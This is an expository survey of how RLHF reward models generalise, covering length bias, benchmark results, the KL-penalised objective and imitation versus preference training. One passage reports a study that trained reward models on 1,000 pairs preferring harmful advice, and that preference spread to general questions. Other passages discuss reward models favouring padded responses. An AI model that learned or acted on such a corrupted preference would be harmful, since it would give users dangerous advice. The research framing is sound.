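### Two readings of the same comparisons

A is also twice as long as B, so its lead of 1.39 could come entirely from its 40 extra words, worth 0.035 each, rather than from the key points. This matters for summary F, which has only two key points padded out to 100 words.

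| Summary | Key points | Words | Invented claims | Score if key points count | Score if length counts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (judged) | 4 | 80 | 0 | 2.23 | 2.23 |
| B (judged) | 2 | 40 | 0 | 0.85 | 0.85 |
| C (judged) | 2 | 40 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| D (new) | 4 | 80 | 1 | 1.39 | 1.39 |
| E (new) | 5 | 100 | 0 | 2.93 | 2.93 |
| F (new) | 2 | 100 | 0 | 0.85 | 2.93 |

The two readings differ only on summary F, which has a 20% chance of beating A if key points count and a 67% chance if length counts.

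Liu, Shi and Sun state the general rule: comparisons can identify only those weights that affect differences in reward. Let $\Delta_i$ be the difference between the features of the two responses in comparison $i$, and $\eta$ the weights. If some direction $v$ satisfies $v^\top \Delta_i = 0$ for every comparison, then

$$(\eta + c\,v)^\top \Delta_i = \eta^\top \Delta_i$$

for any number $c$, and the data cannot determine $c$. In the example, $v$ adds 1 to the weight of a key point and subtracts 1/20 from the weight of a word. Between A and B these changes cancel, because $2 \times 1 - 40 \times \tfrac{1}{20} = 0$. Between F and A they do not.

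Training still produces one answer, which depends on how the network encodes the features. Suppose the features are fixed, the weights start at zero, and each training step changes the weights in proportion to the feature differences. If the network encodes length in words, A and B differ by 2 in key points and 40 in length. Length then gets almost all the credit, and F's predicted chance of beating A is 66% or 67%. If the network encodes length in units of 20 words, both differences are 2, the credit splits evenly, and F's chance is 41%.

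New comparisons can settle the question if they separate the two features. People could compare B with F, which have the same key points but different lengths. They should choose F half the time if only key points matter and 89% of the time if only length does.

*Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment* (2025) shows how much reward models can differ even when trained on the same real data. The researchers trained ten reward heads on the same preference dataset, using identical features from a frozen language model. On four sets of test prompts, the median variance of the ten scores for a response was above 3. This corresponds to a standard deviation of more than 1.7, which is larger than the score gap that corresponds to an 80% win rate. The scores differed by more than constant offsets, so the heads differed in which responses they scored higher and by how much.

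### What pretraining contributes

A scalar head can weigh only the features that the network represents. A network with random weights would have to learn to recognize key points and invented claims from the comparisons alone. A pretrained language model already represents much of what a text says, because this helps it predict the next word.

If pretraining supplies the features, the choice of base model should affect how well a reward model generalises. In *RewardBench 2*, Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025) trained reward models on several base models and two sets of preference data. Combining the two datasets improved average performance on every base model. In mathematics, however, the base model mattered far more than the data. Reward models built on Qwen 2.5 7B Instruct, which is strong at mathematics, beat ones built on Llama models ten times the size. Two base models with the same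 pretraining but different post-training also produced different reward models, so post-training adds useful features too.

*Helping or Herding?* (2023) had earlier found the same dependence on a smaller scale. Its 25 reward models were nearly equally accurate on data like their training data, but diverged on unfamiliar data. Pairs of models agreed substantially less when their base models came from pretraining runs with different random seeds.

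Features that apply across many subjects can let a reward model extend a preference far beyond the comparisons it was trained on. *Compression Precedes, Content Decides* (2026) trained reward models to prefer harmful advice, using 1,000 comparison pairs from eight areas such as medicine, law and sport. The preference carried over to open-ended general questions. This did not happen in a control model that learned a harmless preference from the same amount of training. Such broad generalization is useful only if the labels are sound.

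### The 2017 benchmark results

Christiano and colleagues could measure generalisation because their benchmark tasks had a true reward, which they hid from the agents and used only for grading. The 700 comparisons for a robotics task covered at most 47 minutes of footage, less than 1% of the agent's behaviour, and the reward model had to score the rest.

Agents trained on the learned reward nearly matched ordinary RL on all eight simulated robotics tasks, although training was less stable. Human labels were 50 to 100 percent as efficient as labels from a program that knew the true reward, except on the four-legged robot, where they were better. With 1,400 labels from the program, agents did slightly better than with the true reward. Christiano and colleagues suggest that the learned reward also gave credit for behaviour that usually leads to success, which made the task easier to learn. Each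 result with human feedback came from a single run, and one of the researchers supplied the feedback on two of the tasks.

The Atari results varied from game to game:

| Games | Labels from a program | Human labels |
|---|---|---|
| BeamRider, Pong | Matched or came close to the true reward, even with 3,300 labels | Similar to the program's labels or slightly worse on most games |
| Seaquest, Qbert | Eventually came near the true reward, but learned more slowly | Never passed the first level of Qbert |
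| Space Invaders, Breakout | Improved substantially but never matched the true reward | Similar to the program's labels or slightly worse on most games |
| Enduro | Learned with difficulty | Beat an agent trained on the true reward |

On many games, human labels worked about as well as a set of the program's labels that was 40% smaller. Christiano and colleagues list labelling mistakes, inconsistency between contractors and uneven timing as possible reasons why the human labels were less effective.

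The difference between robots and games fits the shared-features explanation. The true rewards in the robotics tasks were simple functions of distances, positions and velocities, and the reward model received measurements of this kind as input. In the games, it had to learn which objects mattered from the screen images, without pretraining.

### Four kinds of novelty

A reward model for language can meet something new in at least four ways:

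- *New responses.* The policy writes something unlike the responses that people compared.
- *New prompts.* Users ask about other subjects, or ask for something else.
- *New annotators.* The people whose preferences matter are not the ones who supplied the labels.
- *Outputs better than any judged.* The response has more of a good quality than anything in the training data, as E does.

A reward model that succeeds at one kind of generalisation may fail at another. *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (Liu, Xu et al., 2025) divides the problem differently, into generalisation to new responses, questions and domains, and concludes that current reward models are still unreliable at all three.

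### New responses

In one experiment that Liu, Xu and colleagues describe, a reward model was 72.3% accurate on familiar prompts and responses. Replacing some words in the responses with random ones cut its accuracy to 65.7%, while translating the prompts into other languages cut it only to 70.3%. Llama models tend to write fewer and more structured reasoning steps than Qwen models, so a reward model trained on responses from one family can also score the other's inaccurately.

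Length is the best-studied misleading feature. In *WorldPM*, Wang, Lin and colleagues (2025) trained models with 1.5 to 72 billion parameters on 15 million pairs of StackExchange answers, using readers' votes as labels. Very early in training, the model chose correctly 82% of the time when the preferred answer was longer, but only 57% of the time when it was shorter. With more data, the first figure stayed about the same while the second kept rising. Larger models also depended less on length. In terms of the example, the model first relied on word count and later learned features that predicted the preferred answer in both kinds of pair.

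RM-Bench, a benchmark of small differences in content, tests this directly. In its easy pairs, length and formatting favour the correct response. In its hard pairs they favour the wrong one, much as length favours F. A model that guessed would score 50%. *Patterning in Practice* (2026) collects results for many reward models, including these four from the AI company Skywork:

| Reward model | Easy | Normal | Hard |
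|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B-v0.2 | 88.9% | 71.9% | 42.1% |
| Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B-v0.2 | 70.5% | 74.2% | 49.3% |
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B | 91.9% | 85.7% | 70.1% |
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B | 97.0% | 95.0% | 86.5% |

The two older models did no better than chance on the hard pairs, and the larger did worse. The two newer ones improved mainly through better data. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (Liu, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) kept the ordinary Bradley-Terry loss but trained on 26 million selected comparisons, most with labels that AI models had supplied or checked.

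Their selection method is a large-scale version of asking people to compare B with F. After each round of training, they tested the reward model on pairs that people had carefully checked, sometimes with a search engine or by running code. For every pair that the model got wrong, they looked up as many as eight similar pairs to label next. If the model got a pair right with probability $p$, they looked up $8(1-p)$ similar pairs, rounded up, so a probability of 90% led to only one. New labels therefore went mostly to pairs like those that the model misjudged using its current features.

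The base model still affected performance after the data improved. The newer Llama model beat the newer Qwen model of the same size by 16 points on the hard pairs, although both were trained on the same selected data.

Fixed test sets can also miss responses that expose a particular model's weaknesses. In *Evaluating Reward Model Generalization via Pairwise Maximum Discrepancy Competitions*, Luo, Cao and colleagues (2026) therefore searched for pairs on which two reward models disagreed most, and had a separate judge decide which model was right. These pairs revealed systematic failures of generalisation.

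### New prompts

*Learning to Summarize from Human Feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang et al., 2020) reports an early test of reward models on new subject matter. Models trained on comparisons of Reddit post summaries scored summaries of news articles. The larger model, with 6.7 billion parameters, matched people's choices 66.5% of the time, nearly as often as people agreed with one another (66.9%). But it was also biased toward longer summaries. When people had improved a summary by shortening it, the model scored the improved version higher 62.6% of the time, while human judges preferred it 76.4% of the time.

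Reward models can also generalize to text much less like their training data. Wang and colleagues trained one model on 800,000 preference pairs from all of StackExchange and another on the same number from its mathematics board alone. The mathematics model was almost as good at predicting preferences in general conversation, and on some tests it was better.

| Test | All of StackExchange | Mathematics only |
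|---|---|---|
| Preferences of chat users | 62.8% | 62.9% |
| Questions with checkable answers | 62.1% | 62.0% |
| RMB (helpfulness and harmlessness) | 76.7% | 75.0% |
| RewardBench | 84.4% | 83.3% |
| RM-Bench | 72.5% | 75.0% |

Presumably readers of mathematical answers also reward clarity, relevance and correctness. A reward model transfers less well to subjects that require different knowledge. Liu, Xu and colleagues cite a reward model trained on mathematics to score individual reasoning steps. It did well in physics and chemistry but significantly worse in psychology and history.

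*RewardBench* (2024), the first widely used benchmark for reward models, pairs each prompt with a better and a worse response, covering chat, reasoning and safety. Top models soon scored above 90%, but Liu, Zeng and colleagues found that improvements from about 80% to over 90% did not reliably carry over to seven newer tests. Skywork's older Llama model scored 93.1% on RewardBench, nine points above Claude 3.5 Sonnet acting as a judge, but it scored ten points below Claude on RM-Bench. Of the top 20 models, 16 shared a base model or very similar training data, so the ranking partly measured how well that shared approach suited RewardBench.

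Malik and colleagues designed the successor, RewardBench 2, to be harder to fit by accident. It has 1,865 prompts, about 70% of them unpublished questions from real users. In most categories, the reward model must pick the one good response out of four, so random guessing scores 25%. Leading models scored about 20 points lower than on the original RewardBench. The best model, Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B, averaged 84.1%. It scored 98.4% at spotting off-topic responses and 96.7% on safety, but 77.6% on mathematics and 66.3% on precise instructions such as avoiding the letter "u".

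One category, called Ties, tests the scores themselves. For example, the prompt "Name a colour of the rainbow" has seven correct answers. A good reward model should score all seven above any wrong answer, and the gap between right and wrong answers should be larger than the gaps among the right ones. Otherwise RL would push the policy towards one correct colour more strongly than away from wrong answers.

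Reward models that score higher on RewardBench 2 tend to be better at choosing the best of several responses. Malik and colleagues had 113 reward models each choose the best of 16 responses on a range of tasks, and the correlation between their benchmark scores and the accuracy of their choices was 0.87. Benchmark scores predicted RL results less well. In 17 PPO runs, reward models with scores anywhere from 49.8% to 68.5% produced about equally good policies. Results dropped sharply when the reward model and the policy came from different model families or lineages, or when the reward model had learned from a different mix of prompts, even if its benchmark score was high. A developer who downloads the top-ranked reward model may therefore get a worse policy than one who trains a lower-ranked model to match the policy.

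### New annotators

Ouyang and colleagues tested whether reward models could predict the preferences of new labellers. They divided their labellers into five groups, trained reward models on four and tested them on the fifth. The models predicted the new labellers' preferences with 69.6% accuracy, compared with 72.4% for the labellers who had supplied the training data. The small drop shows that the models had not just memorised individual tastes. But all the labellers worked on the same project under the same instructions, so the result is little evidence of how well the models would predict the preferences of people with other values.

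*WorldPM* tests a larger change of judge, from StackExchange voters to ordinary chat users, trained annotators and GPT-4. With more training data, the models steadily got better at detecting irrelevant answers and deliberate errors. The 72-billion-parameter model also improved on questions with known answers, though the smallest model failed to generalise on any of these. More data did not improve predictions of the three sets of subjective preferences, and sometimes made them worse.

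Differences in taste explain part of this. As training went on, the models' scores depended less on length and formatting, which chat users and GPT-4 still rewarded. Correcting for style revealed that the largest model outperformed the middle-sized one on two of the three sets, but Wang and colleagues could not explain why more training data still failed to help. Judgments of correctness seem to transfer between groups more easily than judgments of what is pleasant to read.

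The broad training on forum data still helped models learn a new group's preferences. After fine-tuning on about 7,000 comparisons by the trained annotators, the largest model scored 69.3% on the coding part of RM-Bench, compared with 60.8% without the forum data. The gains were generally smaller with 800,000 fine-tuning comparisons.

### Written principles and reasoning

Another approach is to tell the reward model which qualities to reward. An ordinary reward model has to infer from people's preference for A over B whether they care about content or length. A model that can follow the instruction "ignore length" could resolve this ambiguity without new comparisons.

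In *RewardAnything*, Yu, Zeng and colleagues (2025) built a model of this kind. It reads a principle, a prompt and several responses, writes out its reasoning, then scores and ranks the responses. RL training rewards the model when its scores and rankings match a reference, with larger penalties for larger mistakes. If the reference scores are 5, 2 and 1, swapping the first two brings a larger penalty than swapping the last two.

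The RewardAnything team wrote 200 principles and set aside 50 for testing. Their benchmark, RABench, contains 1,002 rankings of responses by how well they follow a given principle. Four AI models supplied the judgments, and the team kept only rankings that two people both accepted. Existing reward models generalised poorly to the unfamiliar principles, while RewardAnything adapted to them without retraining. But the principles all concern content, structure, tone, logic or style, so the benchmark tests new combinations of familiar qualities more than wholly new values.

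In *RMGAP*, Zhou and Li (2026) put the preference into the prompt. For each task, they generated four responses in different styles, then had language models write a prompt to suit each one. One prompt asks for a precise legal definition of armed robbery, and another asks for an explanation for teenagers at a safety workshop. The same response should win under one prompt and lose under the other. The best of 24 reward models chose correctly between two responses 69.97% of the time and among four responses 49.27% of the time, compared with 50% and 25% by chance. Reward models with a scalar head led the ranking, but most of the language models that competed with them as judges were general-purpose models rather than models trained to reason about rewards.

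Whether reasoning helps a reward model depends on the comparison. Liu, Xu and colleagues collect experiments in which reward models with and without reasoning shared the same base model and had to pick the best of 32 answers. On physics questions outside the training data, reasoning first raised accuracy from about 64% to 73%. On mathematics problems harder than those in the training data, it raised accuracy from about 39% to 44.6%. Models that reason can use their knowledge to check an answer instead of relying on its general appearance, though they take longer.

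The advantage disappears across different base models and training sets. *Skill-RM* (2026) compares published systems on three benchmarks, including JudgeBench, which *Diffusion Reward Models* (2026) describes as testing factual and logical correctness more than taste.

| Reward model | How it scores | RewardBench 2 | RM-Bench | JudgeBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B | Scalar head | 84.1 | 92.8 | 80.0 |
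| RRM-32B | Reasons first | 70.1 | 85.4 | 76.0 |
| RationaleRM-Qwen3-30B-A3B | Reasons first | Not reported | 87.1 | 82.0 |
| Auto-Rubric-Qwen3-32B | Applies written criteria | 82.3 | 88.1 | 80.9 |

An 8-billion-parameter model that only outputs a number beats models about four times its size on two of the three. Its huge training set may have given it the same benefit that the others get from reasoning.

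### Outputs better than any that people judged

Benchmarks rarely test the kind of prediction that the model made about E. Most of the responses in them come from existing language models, and someone has to be able to judge which response is better. A reward model could therefore do well on every benchmark and still misjudge responses that are better than the ones in the benchmarks.

The formula for the summaries can mislead because it is based on comparisons of summaries with two and four key points but assigns a score to any number. A summary with 20 key points in 400 words would score 11.1 higher than A, which implies that readers would almost certainly prefer it, but readers who wanted a summary might well prefer A. Scoring a summary with five key points extends the data only modestly, while scoring one with 20 depends entirely on the assumption that more key points are always better.

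Mathematics offers a partial test, because a program can check answers to problems harder than those in the training data. Liu, Xu and colleagues report one study in which reward models trained only on easy problems helped choose answers to hard ones. Giving more weight to highly scored answers improved results by 8% to 10% over a majority vote. But they also report that reward models trained on school-level and ordinary competition problems become less accurate on more difficult competitions. The features of good reasoning on easy problems still help identify good answers to hard ones, but the reward model makes more errors as the problems get harder.

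The 2017 system mostly avoided the problem. Its agents improved far beyond their first random attempts, but people kept comparing new clips throughout training, so the reward model never had to score behaviour much better than its latest examples. When Christiano and colleagues instead collected all the comparisons at the start of training, the reward model captured only part of the true reward.

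## How can a model become better than its demonstrations?

A model that imitates demonstrations perfectly is as good, on average, as the people who wrote them. To do better, it needs information about which outputs to produce more often. In RLHF, the reward model provides this information by scoring outputs, and the RL stage shifts probability from low-scoring outputs to high-scoring ones.

### What imitation copies

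Let $p(y \mid x)$ be the probability that a randomly chosen demonstrator answers prompt $x$ with response $y$. With unlimited demonstrations, supervised fine-tuning maximises

$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim p}\big[\log \pi(y \mid x)\big] = -H(p) - \mathrm{KL}(p \,\|\, \pi).$$

The entropy $H(p)$ measures how varied the demonstrations are, and training cannot change it. The KL divergence measures how far the policy's probabilities are from the demonstrators', and it reaches its minimum, zero, only when the two match. The best imitator therefore reproduces the whole distribution, including the errors. If one demonstrator in ten invents a claim, it will do so too, one time in ten.

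*Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues, 2020) gives two problems with the imitation loss as reasons to train on preferences. The loss does not distinguish an invented fact from an unusual synonym, and it trains the model to make bad demonstrations probable along with good ones.

A model trained by imitation can do somewhat better than its demonstrators when their mistakes differ. If six people in ten solve a sum correctly and the other four each get a different wrong answer, a model that imitates them but always gives its most probable answer will be right every time. This only helps if the most common answer is a good one.

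### The KL-penalised objective

The RL stage usually starts from the imitating model and keeps it as the reference policy, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$. For each prompt it looks for the policy that achieves

$$\max_\pi \; \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \beta\, \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi(\cdot \mid x) \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}(\cdot \mid x)\big).$$

The first term is the average reward, and the second is the KL penalty, weighted by $\beta$. According to Stiennon and colleagues, the penalty encourages the policy to keep exploring instead of collapsing onto one kind of answer, and it keeps the outputs similar to those on which the reward model was trained. RL had made the InstructGPT models worse at some standard language tests, so Ouyang and colleagues added a third term for the final models that rewarded them for predicting ordinary pretraining text.

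The objective has an exact solution. Leaving out the prompt to keep the notation short, define

$$\pi^*(y) = \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\, e^{r(y)/\beta}}{Z}, \qquad Z = \sum_{y} \pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\, e^{r(y)/\beta},$$

where $Z$ makes the probabilities add up to 1. Taking logarithms and rearranging gives

$$r(y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi^*(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)} + \beta \log Z.$$

Substituting this for the reward in the objective cancels the reference policy:

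$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}[r(y)] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}) = \beta \log Z - \beta\, \mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi^*).$$

The first term on the right is the same for every policy. The second is a penalty that is zero only when $\pi = \pi^*$, so $\pi^*$ is the best policy. Its probability for each output is the original probability multiplied by an exponential of the reward, then rescaled so that the probabilities sum to 1.

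### The four summaries again

Suppose a model trained on demonstrations writes four of the earlier summaries with the probabilities below. A covers four key points, B covers two, E covers five, and F covers two but pads them to 100 words. The rewards are the true rewards relative to B's, and $\beta = 1$.

| Summary | Reference probability | Reward | $e^{r}$ | Product | New probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
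| B | 0.60 | 0 | 1 | 0.60 | 0.27 |
| A | 0.30 | 1.39 | 4 | 1.20 | 0.53 |
| E | 0.05 | 2.08 | 8 | 0.40 | 0.18 |
| F | 0.05 | 0 | 1 | 0.05 | 0.02 |

Dividing each product by their total, 2.25, gives the last column. The mean reward rises from 0.52 to 1.11. Always choosing the imitation model's most probable answer would have lowered the mean reward to 0, because that answer is B, which earns 0.

E is the best summary, but A remains three times as likely because it started out six times as likely. Always writing E would earn a reward of 2.08 and incur a KL penalty of $\log(1/0.05) = 3.00$, for a total of −0.92, compared with 0.52 for the reference policy and 0.81 for the optimal policy. A lower $\beta$ reduces the penalty for large changes. At $\beta = 0.5$, the policy writes A 55% of the time and E 37%, for a mean reward of 1.54. As $\beta$ approaches zero, the probability of E approaches 1.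 These gains depend on the reward being right, since a reward model that scored summaries by word count would promote F as strongly as E.

The new policy is better than the average demonstration, but its mean reward cannot exceed the reward of the best output the reference policy could already produce. The new policy can therefore beat the best demonstrator only if the reference policy sometimes writes things that no demonstrator wrote. Language models do this constantly, because they learn patterns that they can combine in new ways.

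### Outputs that training never tries

If $\pi_{\text{ref}}(y) = 0$, then $\pi^*(y) = 0$ however high the reward. Language models rarely give any text a probability of exactly zero, but a very small probability has nearly the same effect. At $\beta = 1$, a response with a probability of one in a million needs a reward 13.8 higher than that of every other response for the optimal policy to produce it half the time.

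Actual training may not reach that ideal solution, because an RL algorithm learns only from the outputs that the policy samples. A policy that writes a thousand responses to a prompt has about a 0.1% chance of producing that one-in-a-million response even once, and the reward model can't score a response that never appears. The policy has to find good behaviour before training can reinforce it, which is the exploration problem. Even mediocre demonstrations help, because they give useful behaviour a reasonable starting probability.

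### Atari, 2018 and 2019

Early experiments with games showed both effects. *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari* (Ibarz, Leike and colleagues, 2018) used nine games, and an expert game tester had recorded three to nine episodes of each. The agent first imitated the recordings, then trained on comparisons of its own play, as in the 2017 loop. In most runs, a program with access to the game score judged between 1,133 and 6,800 comparisons.

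About 1,000 comparisons were enough for agents to beat pure imitation in seven of the nine games, but beating the expert was harder. In the table, the middle column shows results for agents trained with the most comparisons, plus automatically generated ones that ranked the expert's clips above the agent's early play. The last column shows results for agents trained with the same demonstrations and the real game score.

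| Game | Expert's average | Demonstrations and preferences | Demonstrations and real score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beamrider | 16,204 | 4,100 | 5,170 |
| Breakout | 38 | 85 | 310 |
| Enduro | 641 | 1,200 | 1,930 |
| Hero | 71,023 | 35,000 | 106,000 |
| Montezuma's Revenge | 33,220 | 3,000 | 4,640 |
| Pong | −8 | 19 | 11 |
| Private Eye | 72,415 | 52,000 | 42,500 |
| Q*bert | 89,210 | 14,000 | 21,800 |
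| Seaquest | 74,374 | 500 | 12,400 |

Ibarz and colleagues describe the agents as superhuman in Enduro and Pong. The agents' average score in Breakout was also higher than the expert's, but results varied widely between runs. In the other six games, the agents stayed below the expert. Agents trained on the real score also fell short of the expert in five of those six, so much of the shortfall came from the difficulty of the RL problem and not from the learned reward.

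Without demonstrations, agents trained on preferences made no progress in Montezuma's Revenge or Private Eye, where a player has to make long sequences of moves before scoring. In Enduro, demonstrations made the agent worse because the expert played relatively badly and the training method kept pushing the agent to imitate the expert's moves. Gradually removing this pressure to imitate improved the agent's performance in Enduro but worsened it in the other two games.

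In *Extrapolating Beyond Suboptimal Demonstrations via Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Observations*, Brown, Goo and colleagues (2019) started from deliberately poor demonstrations. For each of eight Atari games, they recorded 12 episodes by a partly trained agent and ranked them by score. Their method, T-REX, trained a reward model on pairs of excerpts to give a higher total reward to the excerpt from the higher-ranked episode. A new agent then trained on this reward with no further feedback. The reward model learns the direction of improvement from the ranking and extends the trend past the best episode, as the key-point formula did for summary E.

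T-REX beat the best demonstration in seven games and scored more than twice as high in four of them. It scored 221 in Breakout, where the best demonstration scored 32, and 587 in Enduro, where the best demonstration scored 84. The imitation method that learned from the same recordings scored below the average demonstration in every game. T-REX's results are strong, but each is the best of three training runs, and the demonstrations were easy to beat. In Q*bert, the best demonstration scored 800 and T-REX scored 32,346, but the human expert in the 2018 experiments averaged 89,210.

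Luck also contributed to the Q*bert score. The learned reward predicted the true score poorly for good play, but the agent happened to discover a repeatable way of luring an enemy off the edge of the board, which no demonstration had shown. In Hero the learned reward failed and the agent scored 0, against 13,235 for the best demonstration. Brown and colleagues also tried replacing the true rankings with the majority choices of paid online workers, who were right about 63% to 88% of pairs, depending on the game. T-REX still beat the demonstrator in five of the eight games.

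### Summaries and instructions, 2020 to 2022

Stiennon and colleagues applied the test to language. Their demonstrations were summaries that Reddit users had written of their own posts. They trained models in the stages InstructGPT later used, and people then chose between each model's summary and the Reddit user's.

People preferred summaries from a 1.3-billion-parameter model trained with human feedback to the human-written ones 61% of the time. For a model ten times its size that had only imitated the human summaries, the figure was 43%, roughly what one would expect from a slightly imperfect copy. The feedback models had learned to write longer summaries, and length explained about a third of the gap between feedback and imitation at 6.7 billion parameters. After a correction for length, people still preferred the 6.7-billion-parameter feedback model's summaries to the human ones about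 65% of the time. In separate ratings, labellers gave its summaries full marks 45% of the time, compared with 23% for the human summaries and 20% for the imitating model.

This is good evidence that a model can exceed the demonstrations it learned from, but weaker evidence against demonstrations in general. Reddit users summarising their own posts are not trying to satisfy a trained evaluator, whereas the comparisons took thousands of hours of work by labellers whom the researchers had coached. Stiennon and colleagues acknowledged that they could not afford to spend the same effort on high-quality demonstrations, which would have been the obvious control.

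In InstructGPT's best-known result, labellers preferred a 1.3-billion-parameter model to the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3. GPT-3 had received neither demonstrations nor preference training, so this result shows the value of the whole recipe, not of preference training alone. Ouyang and colleagues report that a carefully written prompt with examples also improved GPT-3. InstructGPT's responses beat those of the 175-billion-parameter model trained only on demonstrations 73% of the time. This comparison isolates the later stages of training, although those stages also used additional human labour. The main evaluation compared models with each other, not with the labellers' own demonstrations, so it doesn't show whether InstructGPT wrote better answers than the labellers did.

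### Demonstrations and preferences on the same budget

*Balancing the Budget* (Raghavendra, Kang and Ritter, 2025) supplies the missing control by fixing the total number of examples, at several totals of up to 20,000, and varying the split between demonstrations and preference pairs. It fine-tunes Llama and Qwen models with fewer than 10 billion parameters on summarising, helpfulness, following instructions and school mathematics. The preference stage uses DPO, which trains the policy directly on the pairs.

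With fewer than 1,000 examples, demonstrations alone worked best. With more, mixtures of demonstrations and preference pairs did better, often with about three pairs for each demonstration. On three of the four tasks, 5,000 examples, a quarter of them demonstrations, matched 20,000 examples, three-quarters of them demonstrations. Preference pairs therefore helped in a way that the same number of extra demonstrations did not. They can also be cheaper. When Raghavendra and colleagues generated mathematics data with GPT-4o, a demonstration cost $0.0023 and a preference label $0.0011. However, the comparison doesn't fully separate preferences from imitation, because every preference pair includes a preferred response that the model can also learn to copy.

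Dropping demonstrations worked badly, especially in mathematics. The base model often answered with a single word or phrase, even when the prompt asked for steps, and preference training alone did not teach it the required format. Spending less than 10% of the budget on demonstrations fixed this and improved results on mathematics by 15% to 20%. The formula for $\pi^*$ suggests that preference training alone failed because step-by-step answers had a low reference probability and the KL penalty discouraged raising it. Lowering $\beta$ helped slightly, which is consistent with this explanation.

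In *Scaling Near-Optimal SFT-RL Annotation Budget Allocation from Small to Large LLMs*, Wang, Verma and colleagues (2026) study how precisely a developer needs to choose the mixture of demonstrations and preferences. They tested five proportions, from all preferences to all demonstrations, on models with up to 14 billion parameters. Most runs used DPO, but some used GRPO, an RL algorithm that samples several responses to a prompt and compares their rewards. On most tasks, the proportions that came within 10% of the best result covered 55% to 75% of the possible range. When they varied the relative price of the two kinds of data, they left out training without demonstrations because it consistently did worse.

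A 10% tolerance is generous, though. If the best mixture solves 80% of the problems, one that solves 72% still counts as nearly optimal, and a difference of that size could be most of what preference training contributes. Wang and colleagues also tested models only on tasks like those in the training data, so their results provide little evidence about whether imitation or preference training carries over better to new tasks.

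### Would good demonstrations have been enough for ChatGPT?

In a comment on *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*, Oliver Habryka objected to Paul Christiano's view that imitation works nearly as well as RLHF. He wrote that the claim confused him so soon after ChatGPT, since RLHF was approximately the only difference between ChatGPT and GPT-3. He guessed that ChatGPT's success had the same effect as about $10 billion of extra investment in AI capabilities, and that RLHF deserved most of the credit.

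Christiano replied that a closer comparison was between OpenAI's text-davinci-002, which was tuned with supervised learning, and text-davinci-003, which was trained with RLHF. The results he had seen suggested a real but modest difference. He attributed ChatGPT's impact to its conversational format, easy public access, and the fact that the public didn't know how much language models had already improved. He thought supervised training on good dialogues would have had a very similar effect. Habryka doubted this, because writing such dialogues would be laborious and would give developers less precise control over things like controversial statements.

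The disagreement is partly about different quantities. A 73% win rate over the imitating model is a substantial gain in labellers' preferences, but we can't infer from it how many fewer people would have used a ChatGPT trained only by imitation. In a later footnote, Christiano wrote that he still thought RLHF was great but that people overestimated its practical effect compared with the training methods developers would otherwise have used. Habryka's comparison with GPT-3 can't show how much RL contributed either, because the models had also improved in other ways and OpenAI's recipe included demonstrations as well as RL.

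### Eliciting abilities or creating them

Another argument for a modest view of RLHF is that it brings out what a model can already do. Under the superficial alignment hypothesis of 2023, the best-known form of this argument, a model learns nearly all its knowledge and abilities in pretraining, and alignment teaches it which formats to use with people. The hypothesis covers supervised fine-tuning as well as RLHF. *EvoLM* (2025) summarises evidence on both sides. One study found that performance kept improving with more fine-tuning examples, which is hard to explain if the model is only learning a format. Others found that RL on reasoning tasks amplifies behaviour from pretraining and may not produce new patterns of reasoning.

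Whether RLHF can give a model new abilities depends on what counts as an ability. *The Hidden Link Between RLHF and Contrastive Learning* (2025) defines a model as having the capacity to answer a question if it gives the correct answer a probability above zero, and concludes that RLHF doesn't fundamentally extend a model's capabilities. That conclusion follows almost automatically from the definition, because a language model's output layer gives every possible next word some probability. By this definition, even an untrained network has the capacity to write a correct proof.

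Under a definition closer to ordinary use, a model has an ability if it produces the answer often enough for anyone to see it. Reweighting can create abilities in this sense. Suppose a solution needs 20 steps and the model gets each one right half the time. It completes the solution about once in a million attempts, even though each correct step is common. If training raises the success rate of each step to 95%, the model completes the solution 36% of the time. Training can achieve this if partial progress raises the reward, because responses with more correct steps then become more frequent long before the first complete solution appears.

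*On Distinguishing Capability Elicitation from Capability Creation in Post-Training* (2026) defines elicitation as training that makes a model more reliable at behaviour it can already realistically reach, and creation as training that brings new behaviour within reach. The paper argues that supervised fine-tuning and RL can each do either, but that an update which stays close to the reference model mainly reweights existing behaviour. The formula for $\pi^*$ describes this kind of update.

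However, the policy only has to stay close to its reference within a single round. If a developer uses the new policy as the next reference and repeats the training, the exponential factors multiply, so two rounds at $\beta = 1$ give the same result as one round at $\beta = 0.5$. After enough rounds, the policy can be very far from the original model.

*Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* (2026) measures how short a program can be and still reach a given level of performance using the model, rather than whether an ability is present. Strong performance takes far shorter programs with post-trained models than with pretrained ones. This fits the view that post-training mostly makes abilities easier to reach, and suggests that the change in accessibility is large.

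### The value of a detour

Another puzzle about RLHF is why a separate reward model would help. The reward model learns only from the comparisons, and the policy then learns only from the reward model. Processing data can't add information, so training the policy directly on the comparisons should work at least as well. *All Roads Lead to Likelihood* (Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues, 2025) proved that the two methods lead to the same policy under ideal conditions, mainly that the policy and the reward model can represent the same set of rewards.

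In practice, training a reward model first worked better than training directly on the human comparisons. Swamy and colleagues tested both routes by training Pythia models, a family of small open language models, to summarise Reddit posts, using the same data, starting model and optimiser. The direct route applied DPO to the original comparisons. In the other, the policy wrote 25 summaries of each post, a reward model trained on the same comparisons ranked them, and DPO trained the policy on the best and worst. When GPT-4o judged the summaries, the second route's win rate was about 10 to 12 percentage points higher, and the gap stayed about the same when the researchers used fewer comparisons. A round of the second method also improved a model that had already trained directly on the comparisons, with no new human data.

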